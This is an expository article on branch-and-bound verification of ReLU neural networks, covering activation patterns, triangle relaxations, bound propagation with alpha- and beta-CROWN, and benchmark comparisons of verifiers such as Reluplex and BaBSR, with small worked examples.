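# Branch-and-bound verification of neural networks, and why trained networks use few of their possible activation patterns

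## What is being verified, and what is an activation pattern?

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some set, including inputs nobody has tried. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) traces the first method to 2001. That method handled simple networks with one hidden layer. Researchers could verify larger networks only from around 2017, when they began to exploit the structure of a common type of neuron, the rectified linear unit (ReLU).

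A ReLU neuron is either on or off for any given input, so a network with N of them has up to 2^N on/off combinations, or activation patterns. Checking every pattern separately would show whether a property holds, but 300 neurons already allow more than 10^90 patterns. Verifiers can still prove many properties of such networks, often using branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and rules out large groups of them at once. In a largely separate line of work, theorists studying how complicated deep networks are in practice found that trained networks use far fewer patterns than their size allows. This could explain the verifiers' success, but how well it does so depends on which patterns are counted and over which inputs, and researchers in the two areas often count different things.

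### Properties, input regions and counterexamples

In a ReLU network, each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant, the bias, to get its pre-activation z. It then outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which is z when z is positive and zero otherwise. The output layer usually omits the ReLU. Apart from the kink at z = 0, everything in the network is linear, in the loose sense that allows a constant term.

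A verification problem has two parts, an input region and a property of the output. The standard example is the label of an image. Take a picture a of a handwritten digit that the network correctly labels y, and let every pixel change by at most a small amount ε. The input region is the resulting box around the picture,

C = {x : |x_j − a_j| ≤ ε for every pixel j},

and the property is that the score for y stays above the score for every other label i:

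f_y(x) − f_i(x) > 0 for every x in C and every i ≠ y.

*When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) calls this property local robustness, and an input in the box that violates it an adversarial example. In one of the paper's examples, turning a single pixel green in a dashboard-camera image of a red traffic light changes the network's answer from red to green. A proof of local robustness covers only the box around one image.

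Bunel and colleagues reduce all such properties to one form. They append layers to the network so that it ends in a single number f(x), which is positive exactly when the original property holds. For a classifier of the ten digits, f(x) is the smallest of the nine score differences. Verification then means proving that f(x) > 0 for every x in C, and any x in C with f(x) ≤ 0 is a counterexample. The property holds throughout C exactly when the minimum of f over C is positive, and that minimum is the margin by which it holds.

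A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show most of what follows:

f = 2.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), with x1 and x2 both between −1 and 1.

The claim is that f is above 0 on the whole square. (Kwiatkowska and Zhang use the same two hidden neurons as the first layer of a slightly larger worked example.)

Testing individual points cannot prove the claim, because the square contains infinitely many. The value of f is 2.5 at the centre and 1.5 at (0.5, 0.2), and a thousand random points would all give positive values. If the constant were 1.99 instead of 2.5, the claim would be false, but only along a thin strip at the right-hand edge that covers about 0.25% of the square. A hundred random points would all miss that strip more than 75% of the time. For images the odds are usually far worse, because the box around a picture with 784 pixels has about 10^236 corners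 alone.

In practice, testers search for bad inputs instead of drawing them at random. An adversarial attack typically starts somewhere in the box and follows the network's gradient towards a wrong answer, but it can also miss bad inputs. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks to give wrong answers at chosen points while resisting attack elsewhere. They discarded the points that a stronger attack could still find and kept 206 hidden counterexamples. Because they planted these deliberately, the number doesn't indicate how common such points are in ordinary networks, but the examples show that a failed attack doesn't prove there are no bad inputs.

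A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Many useful methods are sound but incomplete. They replace the network with a relaxation, a simpler set of constraints that allows all the network's true behaviours and perhaps others. If nothing the relaxation allows violates the property, the property holds; otherwise the method has no answer. Kwiatkowska and Zhang note that such methods scale better than complete ones. Usage varies slightly, and Bunel and colleagues reserve "unsound" for methods that can only disprove properties, which is roughly what an attack does.

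### Why one pattern means one linear function

An activation pattern is the list of which neurons are on (pre-activation above zero) and which are off for a given input. An activation region is the set of all inputs that share one pattern.

In the example, the first neuron switches between off and on at the line x1 + x2 = 0, and the second at the line x1 − x2 = 0. These lines are the diagonals of the square and cut it into four triangles. In the left triangle both neurons are off, so f = 2.5. In the top triangle only the first is on, so f = 2.5 − x1 − x2. In the bottom triangle only the second is on, so f = 2.5 − x1 + x2. In the right triangle both are on and the two x2 terms cancel, so f = 2.5 − 2·x1.

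Inputs in the right-hand triangle satisfy x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 as well as the limits of the square, and the task is to minimise 2.5 − 2·x1 over them. The largest possible x1 is 1, so the minimum is 0.5, and the claim holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the triangle. This is a linear program, which means minimising a linear function subject to linear inequalities. The inequalities include the border lines, where a pre-activation is exactly zero, but f has no jumps, so the same formula holds there. The minima in the other triangles are 0.5 (top), 0.5 (bottom) and 2.5 (left), so the claim is true for the whole square, with a margin of 0.5.

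The same thing happens in a network of any depth. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, write the pattern of each layer as a diagonal matrix D with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. Multiplying by D then does the work of the ReLU. For two hidden layers with weight matrices A1, A2, A3 and biases b1, b2, b3, the output under a fixed pattern is

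f(x) = A3·D2·(A2·D1·(A1·x + b1) + b2) + b3,

and since every matrix in it is now a constant, the whole expression is linear in x.

Linear inequalities also describe the region, and we can derive them layer by layer. First-layer pre-activations are linear in the input, so requiring each to have the sign given by the pattern yields a linear inequality. With those signs fixed, the second-layer pre-activations are also linear in the input, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer. In a six-neuron network that Stargalla and colleagues work through, with inputs x and y, one second-layer neuron has the pre-activation −ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y). If the pattern has the first two of these ReLUs on and the third off, the pre-activation becomes y − x, so requiring the neuron to be on gives the inequality y > x.

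An activation region is therefore a convex set with flat sides, as Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*. One linear program finds the minimum of f on the part of this set inside the input region. If the minimum is above zero, the property holds on that part. Otherwise, the point where f reaches that minimum is a counterexample.

### Activation regions and linear regions

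A linear region is a connected set of inputs, as large as possible, on which the network computes one linear function. It may contain several activation regions. For example, the one-input network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its only linear region is the whole line. But one neuron is on to the right of zero and the other is on to the left, which gives two activation patterns. A third pattern, with both neurons off, occurs only at zero.

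In the two-neuron example the four formulas all differ, so the activation regions and linear regions coincide. Hanin and Rolnick show that there are never more linear regions than activation regions, and that for almost any choice of weights, most activation regions lie in different linear regions. They also describe an exception. When every neuron in some layer is off, nothing from below that layer reaches the output, and many activation regions merge into one linear region.

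Papers use these terms inconsistently. Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" and a few published errors caused by confusing them. Their example network of six neurons has seven activation regions under the strictest definition and three linear regions under the loosest, while the theoretical maximum is 2^6 = 64 patterns. Two of the seven are half-lines, which have no area. Hanin and Rolnick don't count such regions. A verifier can ignore them too, because each lies on the border of a full-dimensional region whose linear program already covers it.

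### Stable and unstable neurons

A verifier usually computes lower and upper bounds on each neuron's pre-activation over the input region before it splits anything. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the usual rule for classifying neurons from these bounds. A neuron is on for every input in the region if its lower bound is above zero, and off for every input if its upper bound is zero or less. In either case the neuron is stable, and the verifier can treat it as linear. If the bounds leave both signs possible, the neuron is unstable.

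Both neurons in the example are unstable on the full square, where each pre-activation ranges from −2 to 2. On the smaller box with x1 between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −0.2 and 0.2, both pre-activations range from 0.3 to 1.2. Both neurons are then stable and always on, so only one activation pattern is possible and one linear program finishes the proof.

Whether a verifier can treat a neuron as stable depends on how tight its bounds are as well as on the network. Consider a second-layer neuron with pre-activation 0.5 + ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1. Its true value is never below 0.5, so no input in this range turns it off. But a verifier that bounds the two ReLU terms separately, the first between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, gets a lower bound of −0.5 and has to treat the neuron as unstable.

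### Five counts that are easy to confuse

*Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) uses a toy network that helps distinguish the counts. Its two hidden neurons have pre-activations 2·x1 and x1 − x2, and the input region has x1 between −1 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 1. In the table, N is the number of neurons and k is the number of unstable ones.

| Count | Ceiling | In the toy network |
|---|---|---|
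| Patterns imaginable | 2^N by definition | 4 |
| Patterns realised over all inputs | 2^N | 4 |
| Patterns realised in the input region | 2^k | 3 |
| Patterns seen on data | number of examples | 1, if the data are one point |
| Subproblems a verifier examines | 2^(k+1) − 1, if it splits only unstable neurons | 7 in a full search |

The missing pattern in the third row has the first neuron off and the second on. It requires x1 ≤ 0 and x1 > x2, which is impossible when x2 is at least 0. Both neurons are unstable because each switches somewhere in the region, so we can't tell from a list of unstable neurons that this combination never occurs. The upper bound 2^k can therefore be well above the actual number of patterns, though it is exact when k is 0. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) uses an upper bound of the same form, 2^C, for the neighbourhoods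 of individual data points, and separately counts the points where C is 0 and a single linear region fills the whole neighbourhood.

Getting the exact number is hard even without an input region. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting the regions of a network with one hidden layer is #P-hard under all six definitions, so computer scientists expect no efficient method for it.

Patterns seen on data are easy to count, but the count is a poor guide to the other quantities. He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, recorded the patterns that images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) produce in trained classifiers. Almost every image had its own pattern, but random inputs to small MNIST networks produced fewer than one distinct pattern per five inputs. The image results don't show that these networks use an enormous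 variety of patterns, because 60,000 images can produce at most 60,000 patterns. They also give no information about the inputs between the images, where a counterexample would lie.

A subproblem is the original problem together with the splits made so far, usually a choice of "on" or "off" for a few neurons. One subproblem can cover a vast number of patterns, and if the verifier proves the property for that subproblem, it never needs to separate them. There can also be more subproblems than realised patterns. A full search of the toy network has seven subproblems and three realised patterns: the subproblems are the starting problem, two with one neuron fixed, and four with both fixed, one of which contains no input. A short search is therefore no evidence that a network has few patterns, and having few doesn't by itself guarantee a short search. Running time depends on the subproblems, and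 *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) treats their number as a good approximation to the total time that bounding requires.

In the worst case, that number is exponential. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), the number of splits that the verifier Marabou makes could grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and the written proof grows with the number of splits. Methods that work region by region have the same weakness. *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) bounds the computation they need by a constant times the number of activation regions times the computation needed to solve one convex program (a class of problems that includes linear programs). However, the largest possible number of regions is exponential in the number of neurons.

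Verification is NP-complete, so no algorithm is likely to remove the difficulty altogether. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that enumerating a network's linear regions is essentially the best possible method in the worst case, provided that the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. This is a standard conjecture that certain logic problems cannot be solved in less than exponential time. A network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons in each hidden layer has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear regions, and enumeration takes roughly that long. With two inputs and one hidden layer this is only n², but the exponent grows with both the number of inputs and the depth. The part of the proof about the number of inputs uses networks that encode the search for a clique, a group of mutually connected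 points in a graph, and a network trained to read digits need not resemble these.

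## How does branch and bound avoid checking every pattern?

A verifier has to examine exponentially many subproblems only if it must separate nearly all the patterns. Branch and bound starts with the whole input region and computes a lower bound on f that holds for every input in the region. If that bound is above zero, the proof is finished. Otherwise, the verifier splits the region and tries again on each part. The method is older than neural network verification, and Bunel and colleagues credit it to a 1960 paper by Land and Doig on discrete optimisation.

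### The algorithm

The verifier keeps a list of open subproblems. At first the list holds only the original problem, with no splits. The verifier then repeats four steps:

1. Take a subproblem off the list and compute a lower bound on f over its inputs.
2. If the bound is above zero, close the subproblem, because the property holds throughout it. This is pruning.
3. Otherwise, evaluate f at one or more inputs in the subproblem. If f is zero or less at any of them, stop and report a counterexample.
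4. Otherwise, choose an unstable neuron with pre-activation z and split the subproblem into two, one with z ≥ 0 and one with z ≤ 0. Put both on the list.

If the list becomes empty, the property is proved.

Step 3 can use any input. Bunel and colleagues try random points in some versions of their program and the point that minimizes the relaxation in others. They also give a more general algorithm that finds the minimum of f itself. It stores the lowest value of f found so far and discards any subproblem whose lower bound exceeds that value. Verification needs only the sign of the minimum, so the verifier can compare each bound with zero from the start.

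The algorithm is sound because the two halves of a split together contain every input of the subproblem they came from. When the list is empty, each input x in the region therefore lies in some closed subproblem, and f(x) is at least that subproblem's positive lower bound. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out that this argument requires only that the bounds be sound. Counterexamples are also valid, because the verifier has run the network on them.

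The search is also guaranteed to end. Each split fixes one of the k unstable neurons, so no chain of splits can be longer than k. Once all k are fixed, f is linear on the remaining inputs, and one linear program settles the subproblem.

### A triangle around each unstable neuron

The simplest way to get a lower bound is interval arithmetic, which passes a lowest and a highest possible value forward through the network. In the example from the previous section,

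f = 2.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), with x1 and x2 between −1 and 1,

both pre-activations lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 2. This gives f ≥ 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5, when the true minimum is 0.5. The bound is poor because it lets both ReLUs reach 2 at the same time. The first can do so only when x2 = 1, and the second only when x2 = −1.

A linear relaxation does better because it keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. Suppose an unstable neuron has a pre-activation z between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, and call its output r. The graph of r against z is flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). It bends upwards, so it never goes above the straight line that joins its two ends. That line is zero at z = l and has slope u/(u − l), which gives

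r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The lower bounds are r ≥ 0 and r ≥ z. Together, the three inequalities describe a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), the smallest convex set that contains the graph. According to Bunel and colleagues, Ehlers introduced this relaxation in 2017 for a verifier called Planet.

Some methods need a single lower line instead of two. The bound r ≥ αz is valid for any α between 0 and 1, since αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

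The upper line is furthest from the true output at z = 0, where the gap is −ul/(u − l). For l = −2 and u = 2 the gap is 1, but for l = −0.1 and u = 2 it is less than 0.1. A neuron whose input range barely crosses zero therefore adds little error.

### Carrying a bound backwards through a layer

Replacing every unstable neuron with a triangle makes all the constraints linear, so a linear program can minimise f over them. Bound propagation, which replaces each ReLU with a single line, requires less computation.

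Suppose f = c + Σ w_j·ReLU(z_j), where the z_j are the pre-activations of the last hidden layer. To get a linear function that is never above f, the verifier replaces each uncertain ReLU with a line. If w_j is positive, it uses the lower line αz_j, which underestimates the ReLU. If w_j is negative, it uses the upper line, which overestimates it. If a neuron is known to be on, its ReLU equals z_j exactly, and if it is known to be off, its ReLU is 0.

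The result is linear in the z_j. Each z_j is a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer before, plus a bias, so the verifier substitutes these sums and repeats the procedure until it reaches the input. To minimise the resulting linear function over a box, the verifier sets each input to its lowest value if its coefficient is positive and to its highest value if it is negative.

The second-layer neuron from the previous section shows both kinds of line at work. Its pre-activation is 0.5 + ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1. The first ReLU has a positive weight, so its replacement is α·2x. The second has a negative weight, so its replacement is the upper line (x + 1)/2. The lower bound on the pre-activation is then

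0.5 + 2αx − (x + 1)/2 = (2α − 0.5)·x.

With α = 1, the minimum of this expression over the interval is −1.5, and with α = 0 it is −0.5, no better than interval arithmetic. With α = 0.25, the coefficient of x is 0 and so is the bound. That is below the true minimum of 0.5, but it is enough to treat the neuron as always on, because ReLU(z) = z whenever z ≥ 0. Whether a neuron counts as stable can therefore depend on the slope, and newer verifiers search for good slopes automatically.

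### The example solved in full

In the two-neuron example both ReLUs have a negative weight, so only the upper lines matter. With l = −2 and u = 2 the upper line is z/2 + 1, and

f ≥ 2.5 − [(x1 + x2)/2 + 1] − [(x1 − x2)/2 + 1] = 0.5 − x1.

The minimum of this bound is −0.5, at x1 = 1. It improves on the −1.5 from interval arithmetic but doesn't prove the claim. At one such point, (1, 1), the true value of f is 0.5, so the verifier hasn't found a counterexample either. It therefore has to split, here on the first neuron.

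With the first neuron off, its ReLU contributes nothing:

f ≥ 2.5 − [(x1 − x2)/2 + 1] = 1.5 − (x1 − x2)/2.

Since x1 − x2 is at most 2, f is at least 0.5, so the verifier closes this subproblem. The subproblem contains two patterns, one with the second neuron on and one with it off, and the verifier handles both without checking them separately.

With the first neuron on, its ReLU is exactly x1 + x2:

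f ≥ 2.5 − (x1 + x2) − [(x1 − x2)/2 + 1] = 1.5 − 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2.

The minimum is again −0.5, at (1, 1), so the split has not improved the bound in this half. At that point the first pre-activation is 2, where the upper line already touched the ReLU. The whole error of 1 comes from the second neuron, whose pre-activation is 0, where the gap is widest. Splitting on the second neuron removes this error and finishes the proof.

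| Subproblem | Patterns covered | Lower bound on f | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 4 | −0.5 | Split on x1 + x2 |
| First neuron off | 2 | 0.5 | Closed |
| First neuron on | 2 | −0.5 | Split on x1 − x2 |
| Both neurons on | 1 | 0.5 | Closed |
| First on, second off | 1 | 0.5 | Closed |

The search tree has three leaves (subproblems the verifier closed without splitting), which together cover all four patterns. Branch and bound saves no real work on a network this small, since the verifier computed five bounds and could have solved four linear programs instead.

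The same procedure quickly disproves the false claim from the previous section, which has 1.99 in place of 2.5. The relaxation's minimum is on the right-hand edge, where the counterexamples lie. Evaluating f there gives −0.01, so the verifier finds a counterexample before making any split.

### Why one bound can settle many patterns

A lower bound computed from a relaxation holds for everything the relaxation allows, including every pattern consistent with the splits made so far. With k unstable neurons and d splits, up to 2^(k−d) patterns remain, and one positive bound rules out a counterexample in all of them. For k = 100 and d = 10, that is up to 2^90 patterns, or about 10^27. The bound can be computed without checking each pattern because the sum has one term for each neuron rather than one for each pattern.

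The bound is positive when the relaxation's error is smaller than the margin, which is the true minimum of f. For a network with one hidden layer, the linear program's bound falls short of the true minimum by at most the sum of |w_j| times the gap −ul/(u − l) over the unstable neurons with negative weights. Neurons with positive weights add no error, because the two lower edges of the triangle follow the ReLU exactly. In the example this sum is 2 and the actual shortfall is 1. If the constant were 3.1 instead of 2.5, the margin would be 1.1 and the first bound would be 0.1, so the verifier could settle all four patterns without a split. In deeper networks the errors also build up, because loose bounds in one layer widen the triangles in the next.

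A verifier can also reduce the error by splitting the input region. In the example, halving the square at x2 = 0 raises the bound from −0.5 to about −0.17. Halving each half gives four horizontal strips with bounds of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, which completes the proof. Both neurons are still unstable in every strip, and each strip contains inputs with three different patterns, but the smaller pre-activation ranges narrow the triangles enough for the proof to succeed.

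*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) describes a very simple complete verifier of this kind, which uses interval arithmetic and repeatedly cuts boxes in half. However, input splitting may never finish if the minimum of f is exactly zero, because the bounds can keep approaching zero without showing whether the minimum is negative.

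Searches on larger networks can be very short compared with the number of conceivable patterns. Xu and colleagues report results for a network that classifies small colour photographs. It has 3,172 ReLUs and therefore 2^3172 conceivable patterns, a number with more than 950 digits. The verifier BaBSR needed an average of 585 branches on a set of "easy" properties, but these were properties it had already solved within 800 seconds, so the average covers only its successes. On the "hard" set for the same network, BaBSR failed to finish within the one-hour limit on 35.2% of the properties. The number of conceivable patterns also overstates the task, since stable neurons never need a split.

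### What has to happen when every neuron is fixed

Once every unstable neuron is fixed, the network is linear and no triangles remain, so bound propagation might seem to be enough. Xu and colleagues show that it isn't, with the function

f = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1.

The two neurons are identical, f is always 0, and the task is to prove that f ≥ 0. Splitting both neurons gives four leaves. The two leaves in which the neurons agree have the correct bound of 0. In the leaf with the first neuron on and the second off, f becomes x, and in the opposite leaf it becomes −x. Bound propagation minimises each expression over the whole interval and returns −1 in both leaves. No neurons are left to split, so the verifier cannot prove the property even though it is true.

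These two leaves contain only the border point x = 0, because x can't be both positive and negative. This basic kind of bound propagation doesn't detect that, since it uses the splits to simplify the network but not to restrict the input. In a linear program that includes the restrictions x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, the only feasible point is x = 0, where f = 0.

Xu and colleagues prove that their method is complete if linear programming detects every leaf that contains no input. Strictly, linear programming must also compute the minimum in the leaves that do contain inputs. Take 0.4 + ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) on the same interval, whose true minimum is 0.4. The triangle relaxation gives −0.1, so the verifier has to split. In the leaf with both neurons on, the formula is 0.4 + x. This is at least 0.4 for x ≥ 0, where both neurons are on, but a bound computed over the whole interval is only −0.6. Their program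 avoids this problem because it also uses linear programs to compute bounds. Since linear programs are slow, it runs them only when bound propagation stops making progress.

### Earlier verifiers as branch and bound

Researchers presented the first verifiers for ReLU networks of useful size as separate algorithms. Katz, Barrett and colleagues built *Reluplex* (2017) as an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. Here, the constraints describe the network, the input region and a violation of the property, so any solution is a counterexample. They tested it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, and reported that it could handle networks ten times larger than existing methods.

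Reluplex assigns a value to every variable and repairs inconsistencies one at a time. Bunel and colleagues illustrate this with the network

y = −ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(−x1 − x2), with both inputs between −2 and 2,

and the claim that y > −5. Reluplex starts with every value at 0, which doesn't satisfy y ≤ −5. It sets the two ReLU outputs to 1 and 4, so that y = −5, although both pre-activations are still 0. Next it repairs the second neuron by changing its pre-activation to 4. That no longer agrees with the inputs, so it moves both inputs to −2. The second neuron is now consistent, but the first has a pre-activation of −4 and an output of 1, and the repairs continue.

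The repairs might never end, so once Reluplex has repaired the same neuron too many times, it splits the problem into one case with the neuron on and one with it off, as in branch and bound. If the linear constraints alone have no solution in one of these cases, Reluplex rules that case out.

Its relaxation is weaker than the triangle because it replaces the sloping upper line with the flat limit r ≤ u. In this network, each ReLU output could then be as large as 4, which gives only y ≥ −8. With triangles, the two upper lines are (z + 4)/2 and (−z + 4)/2, where z = x1 + x2. They always add up to 4, so y ≥ −4, which proves the claim without a split.

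Another approach hands the whole problem to a general-purpose optimiser. Bunel and colleagues take their version from Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, who used it in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017). Each unstable neuron gets a switch δ that must be 0 or 1, along with four inequalities:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ u·δ, r ≤ z − l·(1 − δ).

If δ = 0, the first and third constraints force r to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0, so the neuron is off. If δ = 1, the second and fourth force r = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0, so the neuron is on. All the constraints are linear except the requirement that δ be a whole number.

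Dropping that requirement and letting δ be any number between 0 and 1 gives the triangle again. The last two inequalities allow the largest r when their right-hand sides are equal, which happens at δ = (z − l)/(u − l). Substituting this into r ≤ u·δ gives r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), which is the triangle's upper line. Fixing δ at 0 or 1 is the same as splitting on the neuron.

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) describes Reluplex and Planet as special cases of branch and bound. The 2020 paper extended the comparison to tools based on intervals, including ReluVal, which passes linear expressions in the inputs through the network instead of plain numbers. In this framework, verifiers differ mainly in what they split and how they compute bounds. This made it easy to combine the best parts of several verifiers, as the last four methods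 in the table do.

| Method | What it splits | How it bounds a subproblem |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | Neurons it has often had to repair | Linear constraints with the flat limit r ≤ u |
| Planet | Neurons, with no rule for which comes first | Triangles built once, at the start |
| ReluVal | The input region | Linear expressions passed forward |
| Neurify | Neurons, ranked by gradient | Linear program |
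| BaB | The longest side of the input box | Triangles rebuilt for each subproblem |
| BaBSB | The side that most improves a quick estimate of the bound | Triangles rebuilt for each subproblem |
| reluBaB | The first unstable neuron in the earliest layer that has one | Triangles rebuilt for each subproblem |
| BaBSR | The neuron with the largest estimated improvement | Triangles with cheaper, looser limits l and u |

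### What the comparisons found

The 2017 paper used three test sets, and the 2020 paper used six. The researchers also ran MIPplanet, which passes the mixed-integer encoding to the commercial solver Gurobi and takes the limits l and u from the triangle relaxation. The time limit was two hours per property, except on the two sets of robust digit classifiers, where it was one hour.

| Test set | Networks | Properties | Main result |
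|---|---|---|---|
| CollisionDetection | 6 inputs, hidden layers of 40 and 19 neurons | 500 | Most methods solved all of them in about 10 seconds |
| ACAS | 5 inputs, 6 layers of 50 neurons | 188 | BaBSB solved 98.40% within one hour, Reluplex 79.26% within two |
| PCAMNIST | 5 to 784 inputs, 2 to 7 layers | 27 | More inputs, wider layers and smaller margins made proofs slower |
| Reduced Robust MNIST | 784 inputs, 1,226 ReLUs | 1,200 | BaBSR led on easy properties, MIPplanet narrowly on the hardest |
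| Robust MNIST | 784 inputs, 4,804 ReLUs | 1,000 | BaBSR performed best |
| TwinStream | 5 to 25 inputs, 2 to 5 layers | 81 | MIPplanet performed best |

On the ACAS networks, BaBSB reached Reluplex's success rate about a hundred times faster. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Reluplex and Planet used the free linear programming library GLPK, while the other methods used Gurobi, which may be faster.

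A faster solver probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though. Bunel and colleagues measured the average time per subproblem on a sample of 20 ACAS properties. Planet took 0.0015 seconds, Reluplex 0.30 and BaBSB 1.81, but BaBSB examined far fewer subproblems. The clearest evidence is reluBaB, which splits neurons as Planet does and uses the same triangles, but recomputes l and u after every split. It spent more than a thousand times as long as Planet on each subproblem and still solved many more properties. A better splitting rule also helped. BaBSB needed about a tenth as many subproblems as BaB, which differs only in how it chooses where to split.

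Tight bounds can also take too long to compute. Bunel and colleagues ran a preliminary test on the digit classifiers, using properties that MIPplanet could solve within 100 seconds. In the same time, reluBaB solved none of them despite having the tightest bounds, and Planet, Reluplex and Neurify also solved none. BaBSB solved a few. It had done well on ACAS, where it chooses between only five inputs, but a digit image has 784. BaBSR uses looser bounds that are faster to compute and relies on a good choice of neurons to split. It was the only branch-and-bound method from the paper that could compete with MIPplanet on this test.

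The PCAMNIST results fit the account of margins above. For nearly all methods, properties that were true or false by a wide margin were easy, and those with a narrow margin were much harder. Bunel and colleagues advise caution about generalising from these results because there were only 27 problems.

The TwinStream networks show that a network can be hard to verify even when its whole input space is a single linear region. Each one takes two identical copies of a random network, subtracts one output from the other and adds a positive constant, so its output is the same for every input. As with ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), the difficulty arises because the relaxation treats the copies as if they could behave differently. The two methods that split inputs did worst on these networks, and Reluplex reported counterexamples to several properties even though every property was true.

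On larger networks, the main obstacle was the time spent solving linear programs. Solving one took 0.17 seconds on the reduced digit classifier and more than two seconds on the full one, which has about four times as many neurons. At the slower rate, a verifier can examine fewer than 1,800 subproblems in an hour.

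## How are the bounds made tight and fast enough?

Tighter bounds reduce the number of subproblems but usually take longer to compute. Linear programs are too slow for long searches on larger networks. Bound propagation is much faster, but the basic version gives looser bounds and leaves out the restrictions that splits place on the input. From 2020 onwards, researchers addressed both weaknesses by putting adjustable numbers into the bound. Every permitted setting gives a valid bound, so a program can search for a good one and stop at any time.

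### Choosing the slopes by gradient ascent

Older methods chose the slope α of each lower line αz by a fixed rule. Xu and colleagues tune the slopes by gradient ascent, in a method that later papers call α-CROWN because it extends the bound propagation method CROWN. At each step, the program calculates how the bound changes with each slope, moves all the slopes a little in the direction that raises the bound, and returns any slope that leaves the range from 0 to 1 to the nearer end.

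For example, the neuron 0.5 + ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) from the previous section has the lower bound −|2α − 0.5|, which is the minimum of (2α − 0.5)·x for x between −1 and 1. Starting from α = 1, lowering α by 0.2 four times raises the bound from −1.5 to −1.1, −0.7, −0.3 and −0.1. Smaller steps then bring α to 0.25 and the bound to 0. A program that stops after the first four steps still has a correct bound.

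α-CROWN can give a tighter bound than a linear program with triangles because its slopes also affect the limits l and u on pre-activations in later layers. If the limits on every pre-activation stayed fixed, the best possible slopes would give exactly the same bound as the linear program, and gradient ascent might not find them. Suppose the neuron above feeds into another layer, and its upper limit is 1.5. With a lower limit of −0.5 it is unstable, and its triangle allows an error of up to 0.375. Raising the lower limit to 0 makes the neuron stable and removes the triangle. A linear program can't make this improvement while it runs, because it treats l and u as fixed numbers. Turning them into variables would make the problem nonlinear. In one illustration by Xu and colleagues, α-CROWN started well below the linear program's bound and soon overtook it. A new linear program built with the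 improved limits gave a slightly tighter bound still.

### Turning splits into multipliers

After a split, basic bound propagation treats the chosen neuron as on or off but still minimises over the whole box. In *Beta-CROWN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) bring the missing restriction back with a Lagrange multiplier β ≥ 0. They add βz to the linear bound if the split requires z ≤ 0, and subtract βz if it requires z ≥ 0. For every input that obeys the split, this term is zero or negative, so the result is still a valid lower bound on f. For inputs that break the split, the term is positive when β > 0 and raises the expression, so those inputs lower the minimum less.

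For example, suppose the split is x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and the remaining linear bound is −x1 − x2, with both inputs between −1 and 1. The minimum over the box is −2, at (1, 1), but that point breaks the split. Adding β(x1 + x2) gives

(β − 1)(x1 + x2), with minimum −2·|β − 1| over the box.

The bound is −2 at β = 0, −1 at β = 0.5 and 0 at β = 1. The last value is the true minimum over the half of the box that satisfies the split. At β = 1.5 the bound falls to −1, which is loose but still valid.

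For a whole network, Wang and colleagues collect the multipliers into a vector β and prove that

min f(x) over the subproblem ≥ max over β ≥ 0 of min over x in C of [(a + Pβ)·x + q·β + c].

Here a and c are the coefficients and constant of the ordinary linear bound, while P and q describe how the multipliers change them. If a split neuron is in a deep layer, the verifier adds its term when the backward pass reaches that layer and then continues substituting until everything is linear in x. For a box with centre x0 and half-width ε, the inner minimum is

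(a + Pβ)·x0 + q·β + c − ε·‖a + Pβ‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. In the example, x0 = 0, ε = 1, a = (−1, −1), P = (1, 1), and q and c are zero, which gives −2·|β − 1| again. With the slopes and limits fixed, this expression is concave in β, so gradient ascent can't get stuck on a false peak.

The method, β-CROWN, also solves the completeness problem from the previous section. For f = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), bound propagation failed in the leaf with the first neuron on and the second off. In that leaf, f becomes x, and the splits require x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0. Subtracting 1·x for the restriction x ≥ 0 leaves 0, the correct bound.

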